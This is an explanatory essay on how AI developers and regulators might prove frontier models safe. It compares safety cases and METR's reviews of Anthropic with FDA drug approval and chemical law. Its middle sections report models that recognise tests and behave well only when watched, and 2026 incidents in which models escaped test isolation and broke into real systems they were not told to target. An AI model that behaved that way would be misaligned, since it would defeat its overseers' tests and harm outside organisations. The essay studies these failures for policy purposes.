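*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, real-life counterpart to the hundred-volunteer uplift study at the beginning. LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience signed up for 39 four-hour sessions in a working biology laboratory. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

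Nobody taught the participants the techniques. The study mainly measured how many completed three core tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial is therefore evidence against these models having tripled a beginner's chances, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled or halved those chances. The team chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 330 people per group, according to the sample-size formula.

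Some other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the team divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. They turned to this analysis because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

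Suppose the legal test were whether these models at least double a beginner's chances. A regulator who had to show that they do would lose on this evidence, and so would a developer who had to show that they don't. This was the largest trial of its kind. The researchers registered in advance which outcomes they would measure, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. The funders, who included the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

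The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because later models, and tools built on them, may help more. The trial may also overstate the risk, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker would. A regulator who relied on this trial to approve a model should have let the approval lapse when better models came out.

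### Models that recognise a test

These calculations all assume that a model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) pointed to evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. This matters even if a model has no hidden plan, because training that rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests could teach it to behave well mainly in those situations. Cotra notes that when companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

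If a model can recognise tests, a clean result can be much weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a set of tests would reveal the tendency 90% of the time. A clean result would lower the chance of danger to about 1%. But if a dangerous model would recognise the tests 80% of the time and behave well throughout, the tests would reveal the tendency only 18% of the time, and a clean result would leave the chance of danger at about 8%. Repeating the tests would not help much if the model recognised them all by the same signs.

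Testers can make their tests more realistic, or look for evidence other than behaviour. Wasil and colleagues suggest an exam for the second approach. Someone trains two models to give identical answers in a set of situations, but trains one to ignore instructions when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. The developer has to tell them apart from their internal activity alone. If its methods fail on a model made deceptive on purpose, they provide little assurance about one that might have become deceptive by accident. The exam works like the positive control that some of the bisphenol A studies failed.

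### Tests that reached the outside world

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems while companies and a government institute were testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one case, in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests with reduced safeguards. The models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had instructed them to target.

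In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions told its model Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a human error in an outside partner's test environment had connected it to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records, and announced them on 30 July. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff came across a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched some 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

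The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

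These numbers show how much a failure rate depends on the conditions of the test. Three cases in 141,000 records is about one in 47,000, and a tester who ran 3,000 similar tests would have had a 94% chance of seeing no cases. The rate in the institute's test was about one in five. Nobody could have predicted the second rate from the first, although the two aren't strictly comparable, because the models and tasks differed and the institute's count may include milder behaviour.

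In earlier testing, the testers had not checked their environment well enough and had underestimated what the models would do in it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier documents, so its tests had detected them without showing what they would lead to.

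In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as "very low". The January case had already happened by then, but nobody had noticed it. The absence of known incidents was weak evidence of safety because the company had not yet searched its records properly. In August it raised the rating to "low" because of the incidents, as SiliconANGLE reports in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

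The models in the incidents were running without the safeguards that protect the public versions, so the incidents do not show that the public versions are equally dangerous. Lawmakers have since cited the incidents to support new bills.

### Safety cases

No single test can show that a frontier model is safe, so developers have to combine many weaker pieces of evidence. Engineers in other industries do this with safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that now use them. A safety case has four parts: a claim that a system is safe enough, an argument for the claim, evidence for each step of the argument, and the conditions under which the case holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that the claim must be about the outcome. "We tested the model with the best available methods" is not a safety case, because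 the model could still be dangerous.

A company might want to show that its chatbot will almost never give dangerous instructions about biology. If it sends the chatbot 3,000 varied requests for such instructions and the chatbot refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000. The company might also have a separate program that reads every answer and blocks dangerous ones. If staff plant 300 dangerous answers and the program catches them all, it misses at most one in 100. If the two safeguards fail independently, a dangerous answer gets through at most about once in 100,000 requests. Showing this by testing the complete system would take 300,000 requests instead of 3,300 tests.

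The argument depends on the two safeguards failing independently. If the same trick, such as writing the request in code, defeats both the chatbot and the blocking program, the second safeguard adds nothing and the bound returns to one in 1,000. A good safety case states this assumption openly, so a reviewer knows to challenge it first. The company should also say that the case covers only the version on its own servers, since anyone who downloaded the model could run it without the blocking program.

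A developer can also argue that its model isn't capable of the harm. This is often the easiest argument to support, but it fails when the tests are too easy. METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not set a limit from these tasks alone. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend in capabilities and some information from Anthropic.

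### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety*, by Wasil and colleagues, proposes that governments require cases of this kind. The regulator would list the categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities keep each risk below that level. The paper's illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for a major disaster involving AI-enabled biological weapons, one in 10,000 for a major threat to democratic institutions from misinformation, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Evidence could come from the model's behaviour, internal workings or training, and from the developer's security and emergency planning.

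The idea has a strong precedent in nuclear power. American reactor designers must show that they expect serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The main argument for applying this kind of requirement to AI is that the alternative treats ignorance as safety. *Shifting the burden of proof* criticizes some evaluators for presuming a model safe whenever they find no danger. A model that passed 3,000 tests could still behave dangerously 100,000 times a day.

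Engineers can't observe a reactor for 10,000 years, so they calculate the figure from how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and how those failures combine. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates. Developers also can't repeat a test to measure the chance that a model will contribute to a biological attack, because that chance depends on who gets hold of the model, what they already know and what else they can use.

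This raises again the objection that requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban. *Taking control* (2023) proposes to prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless developers provide affirmative evidence of safety, but concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If no developer can meet a requirement, it stops safe and dangerous models alike. It also gives developers little reason to improve their evidence, since even much better evidence would fail.

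Some supporters would accept that result. They argue that if the possible harm is human extinction, having no way to show safety is a good reason to wait until there is one. The threshold rule can support waiting when the possible harm is large enough relative to the losses from waiting. But the legislator should then defend the measure as a ban and estimate the losses it would cause, instead of presenting it as a rule about evidence.

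Wasil and colleagues avoid part of the objection because they ask for proof that the risk is below a threshold rather than proof that there is no risk. Their proposal still needs a standard of proof that sets how sure the regulator must be that the real risk is below the threshold. The regulator would also have to say whether the threshold applies to each model, each company or each year.

The proposal is easier to apply if regulators set thresholds for things developers can measure. A regulator could cap how often dangerous instructions get past the safeguards, or how much a model improves beginners' results in a trial of agreed size. Such limits are only indirect evidence about catastrophe, and experts would have to argue about how the two are related, but a developer could at least find out whether it had met the limits.

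### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is the closest thing so far to a public trial of a frontier safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The misalignment section of the 186-page August 2026 report is built like a safety case, with numbered claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that serious undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably limit the damage in most scenarios.

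Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

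Anthropic would probably have met a legal standard of "more likely than not" but failed a stricter one. It would have passed because of its model's limited capabilities, the part of its case most likely to stop being true. Those limits protect people only until the next large improvement, and by August Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. A regulator who accepted this case should set the acceptance to expire soon.

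METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. It found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because the argument relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because its own later tests and the lack of any public sign of such automation supported it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

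A regulator that looked only at whether METR agreed with the conclusions would have seen three passes, but METR's reasons were much less favourable to the company. A rule that requires outside review should therefore require the reviewer to assess both whether the conclusion is probably right and whether the developer's evidence is enough to establish it.

These reviews also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but did neither. For the November review, METR saw extensive other private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything.

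### OpenAI adopts safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into the company's own procedures and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

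This puts the burden of production on the people who want to go ahead and makes waiting the default, reversing Kehoe's rule. It also covers the research stage, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A law that applied only to public release would have missed that incident. But this is a company policy, and OpenAI can change it when a competitor releases something better. In September the company was still working on a framework to codify its practices, so outsiders had no fixed standard of proof for judging a case.

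## Consider approval before sale: medicines

American companies may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted their evidence that it is safe and works. People who want AI developers to prove that their models are safe often cite this system. Congress took more than fifty years to build it. Under the first federal drug law, a company could sell almost any medicine without testing it.

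### From no evidence to a 60-day wait

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines, but the government had to find them on the market and prove its case in court. A 1912 amendment also banned false claims of a cure, but it required the government to show that the seller meant to deceive, so someone who sincerely believed in a useless remedy could keep selling it.

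In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, the company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance before shipping the medicine nationwide. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* puts the amount at 240 gallons. FDA inspectors recovered 234, and the rest killed more than 100 people. As The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains, the company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing alcohol.

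The following year, Congress required makers to file evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The FDA could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling. The maker now had the burdens of production and persuasion, but sale was still the default, so a drug could reach the market because an official was too busy to read its file. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, according to *Part III* of the FDA's official history.

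### Thalidomide and the new default

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad were prescribing for morning sickness. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. Clarke notes in *50 Years* that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug. Kelsey thought the safety data were incomplete and refused to approve the application, despite growing pressure from the company. Each time the company sent more data, she had to object again within 60 days to keep blocking it.

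In November 1961 German doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children. If Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had not acted on the application to sell the drug in the United States, it would have taken effect automatically, and Americans could have bought thalidomide a year before that warning.

Some Americans still took thalidomide, because the 1938 law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research. Richardson-Merrell had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients. *Certified Safe* counts 17 American babies with defects from the drug, which was officially still being studied.

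Congress responded with the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. The FDA now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and the drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it. Makers also had to show that a drug was effective. Before testing a drug on people, they could be required to send the FDA animal test results, and doctors generally had to get patients' consent.

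| Law | Evidence the maker must produce before sale | If the agency does nothing | If the evidence of safety is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | None | Sale | Sale |
| 1938 | Safety | Sale after 60 days | No sale, if the agency objects in time |
| 1962 | Safety and effectiveness | No sale | No sale |

Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the 1962 law would have done little to prevent the thalidomide disaster. They are right about the effectiveness requirement, since thalidomide did work as a sedative and the 1938 law already covered safety. But under the new default, keeping a drug like thalidomide off the market no longer depended on one persistent official. The law's research rules also addressed how the drug had reached American patients.

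### What the maker has to show

The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Elsewhere in American administrative law that phrase means a very low standard, but here Congress defined it as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could responsibly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. Congress chose "substantial evidence" over "preponderance", which means more likely than not. The law therefore requires less certainty than an ordinary lawsuit, but it is much stricter about the kind of evidence.

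Justice William O. Douglas described how this worked in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). Hynson sold Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and threatened miscarriage. When the FDA asked for evidence that the drug was effective, the company sent a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. Under the FDA's rules, studies without a comparison group could not prove effectiveness on their own, and the agency would ignore isolated case reports. The Supreme Court accepted those rules and let the FDA refuse a hearing to any company whose evidence plainly fell short of them. But it gave Hynson a hearing because the company's later submissions had met the minimum.

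Today a company usually starts with animal tests, then gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people to look for side effects and a tolerable dose. In the second phase, the company looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients. In the third, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. Before the trial begins, the company specifies the disease, the type of patient and the endpoint, which is the result it will measure. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so the requirement is hard but possible to meet.

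The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial at the usual threshold, so it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. If a company could run eight trials and show only the best two, the chance would rise to about 1 in 60. This is why the FDA asks for the results of every trial, including unpublished ones.

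A trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss a fatal reaction that affects one in 10,000, so the law also imposes duties after approval. Companies must keep records and report side effects. The FDA must withdraw a drug if, given new evidence, the maker can no longer show that it is safe, and the government can suspend sales immediately if the danger is urgent. On paper, then, the maker keeps the burden of persuasion for as long as the drug is on sale.

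### The drugs already on sale

The new law left the FDA with a backlog of drugs it had checked for safety but not for effectiveness. Douglas reports that 9,457 applications had taken effect since 1938 and that about 4,000 of those drugs were still on sale. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up expert panels to review them. By 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products in the review effective and 1,051 ineffective, and 167 cases were still open.

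Roughly a third of the products had therefore been on sale for years without good evidence that they worked for any of their claimed uses. Removing them was slow because old drugs stayed on sale by default. In *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, the Supreme Court noted that separate hearings could have meant 1,000 to 3,500 proceedings, each probably lasting weeks. Requiring companies to produce suitable evidence before they got a hearing made the job manageable. But FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* still listed open cases more than forty years after the law passed.

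Some old medicines reached the market by a different route and stayed on it even longer. Oral phenylephrine, a decongestant, went on sale in 1938, according to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*. In 2023 the FDA's advisers voted unanimously that the usual dose does not work, and the agency proposed removing it the next year. An AI law that covered only new models would leave a similar backlog of old models, although these tend to go out of use much faster than old medicines.

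### Fewer drugs, and later ones

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of what the 1962 law cost. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient between 1951 and 1962, and 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman's model of drug development, based on the earlier years, predicted 41 a year for the later period, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020). Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports his estimate that the law cost patients $300 million to $400 million a year, after allowing for money saved on useless drugs.

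A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that work like this got from policy experts. Some of their objections were sound. New drugs also became rarer in Britain, which had no such law at the time, so something else probably caused part of the fall. Peltzman also judged drugs partly by whether people kept buying them, and concluded that few pre-1962 drugs had been ineffective, but the FDA's review suggests that people had been buying a great many that were.

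But the review's findings don't explain the whole loss. If a third of the 42 new drugs a year had been ineffective and the law had kept out all of them, that would account for 14 of the 26 missing drugs a year and leave 12 unexplained. Some of those 12 would have been minor variations on existing medicines, and some would not have reached the market even without the law, but it would be surprising if none of them had helped anyone.

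Approval also took longer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* reports that the average review went from seven months in 1962 to thirty in 1967. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many medicines reached British patients years before American ones, a delay that became known as the "drug lag". Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol was later found to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Americans were lucky to have missed the drug Wardell used as his example, but the lag did lead to American deaths, because it also delayed safer, effective drugs of the same type.

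Much of the delay came from a shortage of staff rather than from the burden of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. For drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that the typical American review took 322 days, compared with 366 in Europe. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs. A legislator who writes an approval rule for AI should therefore plan the regulator's budget along with it.

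### One standard for every disease

The FDA usually applies the same statistical threshold across diseases, even though a mistake does much more harm in some than in others. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the threshold that would minimize total harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the threshold allowed a 24 to 28% chance of approving a useless drug, roughly ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it allowed only 1.2 to 1.5%.

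This is the threshold rule applied to patients. The exact figures depend on how the team valued side effects and lost years of life. A higher threshold might also tempt companies to test weaker drugs. In practice the FDA is more flexible than a single threshold would be, because it can accept smaller trials or different endpoints for serious diseases. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought "unprecedented net benefits", which makes sense because delay does so much harm in a pandemic.

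### Vioxx

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, after trials with more than 5,000 patients. The next year its maker, Merck, had results from a larger trial comparing it with naproxen, an older painkiller. Among about 4,000 patients in each group, 20 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart rather than Vioxx harming it. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right, and Vioxx stayed on sale.

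In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx after a trial of about 2,600 people, which did include a placebo group, found nearly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking the drug. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and several colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If about 20 million Americans took it, that is one extra case for every 140 to 230 users. Heart attacks are so common that few doctors would have noticed the difference.

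An unresolved doubt about safety would have counted against Merck before approval but worked in its favour afterwards, even though the 1962 law still required the maker to be able to show safety. The FDA hesitated to withdraw a popular drug on disputed evidence. Until Congress changed the law in 2007, the agency also could not simply order a company to run a new safety trial or change a label. It spent more than a year negotiating a warning about the drug's heart risks.

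### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on weaker evidence, partly because AIDS patients could not wait for long trials. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that probably predicts longer life or better health. The company may then sell the drug, but it must confirm the benefit in a later trial.

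Those trials often come late, because a company already selling its drug has little reason to hurry. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirming trials, 35 of which had passed their original deadline. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a trial of about 1,700 women found that it did not work, but it stayed on the market until 2023. Ian Liu and colleagues studied 46 cancer drug approvals with more than five years of follow-up and found that only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirming trial.

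Patients with no other treatment may still be better off under this system, since some of the drugs do work and waiting could kill them. The 1926 approval of leaded petrol had a similar weakness, because it depended on further research that nobody had to do. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a company to start the confirming trial before approval, and made it easier to withdraw drugs that fail. An expiry date on the approval would be stronger still, because the company would lose money by being late.

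### A product with no fixed formula or use

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that simply copying this system would work for frontier models. Regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody understands the possible harms well enough to estimate their probabilities, and the harms can spread beyond the user. Several companies may also contribute to one system, so it might be unclear who should apply for approval.

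A tablet sold today contains the same molecule as the one tested in the trial, but a developer may retrain an AI model every few weeks, and customers can connect it to new tools. The regulator could approve one version at a time and ask for new evidence after any major change. The FDA already does something similar for medical devices that contain AI, whose makers can have a plan for future updates approved in advance. That works for changes the maker controls, but it doesn't help much once people have downloaded a model and can modify it themselves.

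The FDA also approves a drug for a stated use, so everyone knows what to test and the agency can weigh side effects against a known benefit. A general-purpose model has millions of uses. Doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for any use, and David Radley and colleagues found in a 2006 study that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses, most of them with little scientific support. An AI regulator could avoid having to specify uses by listing harms instead, such as help with biological weapons, and leaving customers to judge the benefits. But it would then lose the FDA's ability to accept more risk where a product does more good.

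Drug approval relies on measurable endpoints, which would be the hardest part to replace for AI. A cancer trial can count the patients alive after two years, but no trial can count the catastrophes a model causes, so regulators would have to use surrogate endpoints, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Medical researchers can later check whether a surrogate predicted the outcome they cared about, and often it hasn't. For catastrophic harm from AI, that check might be possible only after a disaster.

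Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent some harms. Someone could steal a model before its release, and in 2026 models broke into outside computer systems while companies were still testing them. Thalidomide exposed the same gap in drug regulation, and Congress responded by regulating research as well as sales. *Certified Safe* similarly proposes that AI developers should need permission before training a very large model, agree security measures and a set of tests with the regulator, and get a second approval before release.

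*Certified Safe* takes the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs, as its main model, and points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The agency had certified the design after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. An AI regulator that could not match the developers' expertise would be tempted to leave much of the checking to them too. It could use outside evaluators instead. The FDA accredits independent organisations to review some medical devices, as AI Now Institute's *Appendix 3* notes.

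One argument for approval is that a regulator would have few models to review, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. *Certified Safe* suggests using computing power to decide which models need approval, but concedes that the cut-off could become outdated. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion weights, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. A fixed cut-off would miss more dangerous models over time, but lowering it would require more companies to seek approval and make the queues longer. Standard drug reviews take up to ten months, and a frontier model may be out of date by then.

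The trial phases for medicines may transfer to AI better than the final approval. A developer could test a model in isolation, then release it to a few thousand vetted users, and then to the public, with new evidence required at each step. The regulator would need security rules from the start, because someone could steal the model during isolated testing.

### Licensing in practice

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said the White House was considering an order under which models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order Trump signed in June was much weaker. It set up voluntary testing for up to 30 days before release and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive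 order* (2026) reported.

Later that month the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic shut the models down because it had no other way to enforce the rule. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) objects that nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Londoño opposes an FDA for AI, partly because officials could use it to punish companies they dislike, but concedes that a process set by Congress would at least be more predictable. The 1962 drug law lists the grounds for refusal, sets a deadline and lets the company appeal to a court, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

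Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, though not in this way. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to write such a power into law.

Other proposals would require developers to get permission or undergo testing before deployment. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 would fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal evaluation programme. Unlike drug approval, the bill would require companies to take part in the evaluation but not to pass it. The developer would have the burden of production, but inconclusive results would not by themselves bar deployment under the bill.

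*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, goes much further. It would ban superintelligent systems outright and pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator had set up rules and a way to review models. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that developers would then need permits. In 1962, by contrast, Congress left existing medicines on sale while the FDA reviewed them, which kept useful drugs available but also kept a thousand ineffective ones on the market. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a slow start by the regulator would delay both safe and dangerous systems.

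The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers. If "uses" includes use by a developer's own staff, the rule would apply before public release, when some of the 2026 incidents happened. Testers would still need a way to examine a model without exposing the outside world to it.

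## Consider data before sale: chemicals

The FDA can study medicines one at a time because companies submit relatively few. Companies sell tens of thousands of industrial chemicals, so a regulator that tried to approve each one would never finish. It could require basic safety data on all of them and save the full review for the ones that look most dangerous. The European Union adopted a law of this kind in 2006, while the United States had made nearly the opposite choice in 1976.

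### The American law of 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act covers most chemicals except those with their own laws, such as medicines and pesticides. When the EPA began reviewing chemicals under the act in 1979, about 62,000 were already on the market. Each could stay there unless the agency showed that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk".

The agency needed data to show that, and the act made data hard to get. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the problem in *Chemical Regulation* (2007). The EPA could order tests on an existing chemical only after finding that the available data were inadequate, that testing was necessary and that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk. But without test results, the agency had little evidence that a chemical might be risky. It could cite large production and substantial exposure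 instead of risk, but it still had to write a formal rule, which could take two to ten years. By 2007 it had required tests on about 200 existing chemicals, or 0.3% of the 62,000.

The EPA could also demand studies that companies already had, and it received nearly 50,000 of them. It could not use that power to require new studies, which gave companies another reason for the deliberate ignorance that Wagner describes.

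A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical and attach any safety data it had, but it did not have to run new tests. Only about 15% of notices included health and safety data, so staff often estimated the danger by comparing the molecule with similar ones. If the agency did not act during this review period, production could start when it ended, as with drugs under the 1938 law. The agency had a lighter burden of proof for new chemicals than for old ones, because it could restrict a new chemical that might be risky if there was too little information to judge it. This difference gave old chemicals an advantage over new ones that might have been safer.

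The EPA also asked companies to provide data voluntarily. In one programme it picked 23 chemicals to which children were likely to be exposed, and companies agreed to supply basic data on 20 of them. After reviewing some of the results, the agency wanted more data on five. By mid-2007 a company had agreed to provide it for one of the five.

### The asbestos ban

Asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, should have been easy to regulate. The EPA spent ten years and reviewed more than a hundred studies before issuing a 1989 rule that banned most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting lives saved in the future, and cost $450 million to $800 million.

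The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but under the act, the agency had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. Smith read the act's options as ranked by burden, with warning labels near the bottom and a total ban at the top. The EPA therefore had to estimate the costs and benefits of each option, starting with the least burdensome, and show that the milder ones would be inadequate. But it had compared the ban only with no further regulation.

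The standard of proof was "substantial evidence", which is usually low, but the agency lost, partly because it had to prove so many things. A legislator can set a low standard of proof and still make the burden very heavy by requiring proof of more things.

Some of the court's criticisms were fair. By the EPA's own figures, the whole rule cost roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, but the ban on asbestos pipe cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved. The agency had also refused to assess the dangers of substitutes, though it conceded that making iron or plastic pipe might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe.

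Car brakes and similar products accounted for more than 102 of the 148 lives. Smith thought the agency had done its most impressive work on these products, and was tempted to uphold this part. But a study the EPA itself had commissioned warned that asbestos-free replacement brakes might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones, and the agency had not investigated. Smith did not require the agency to test every substitute, but it had to consider any credible evidence someone produced that a substitute was dangerous.

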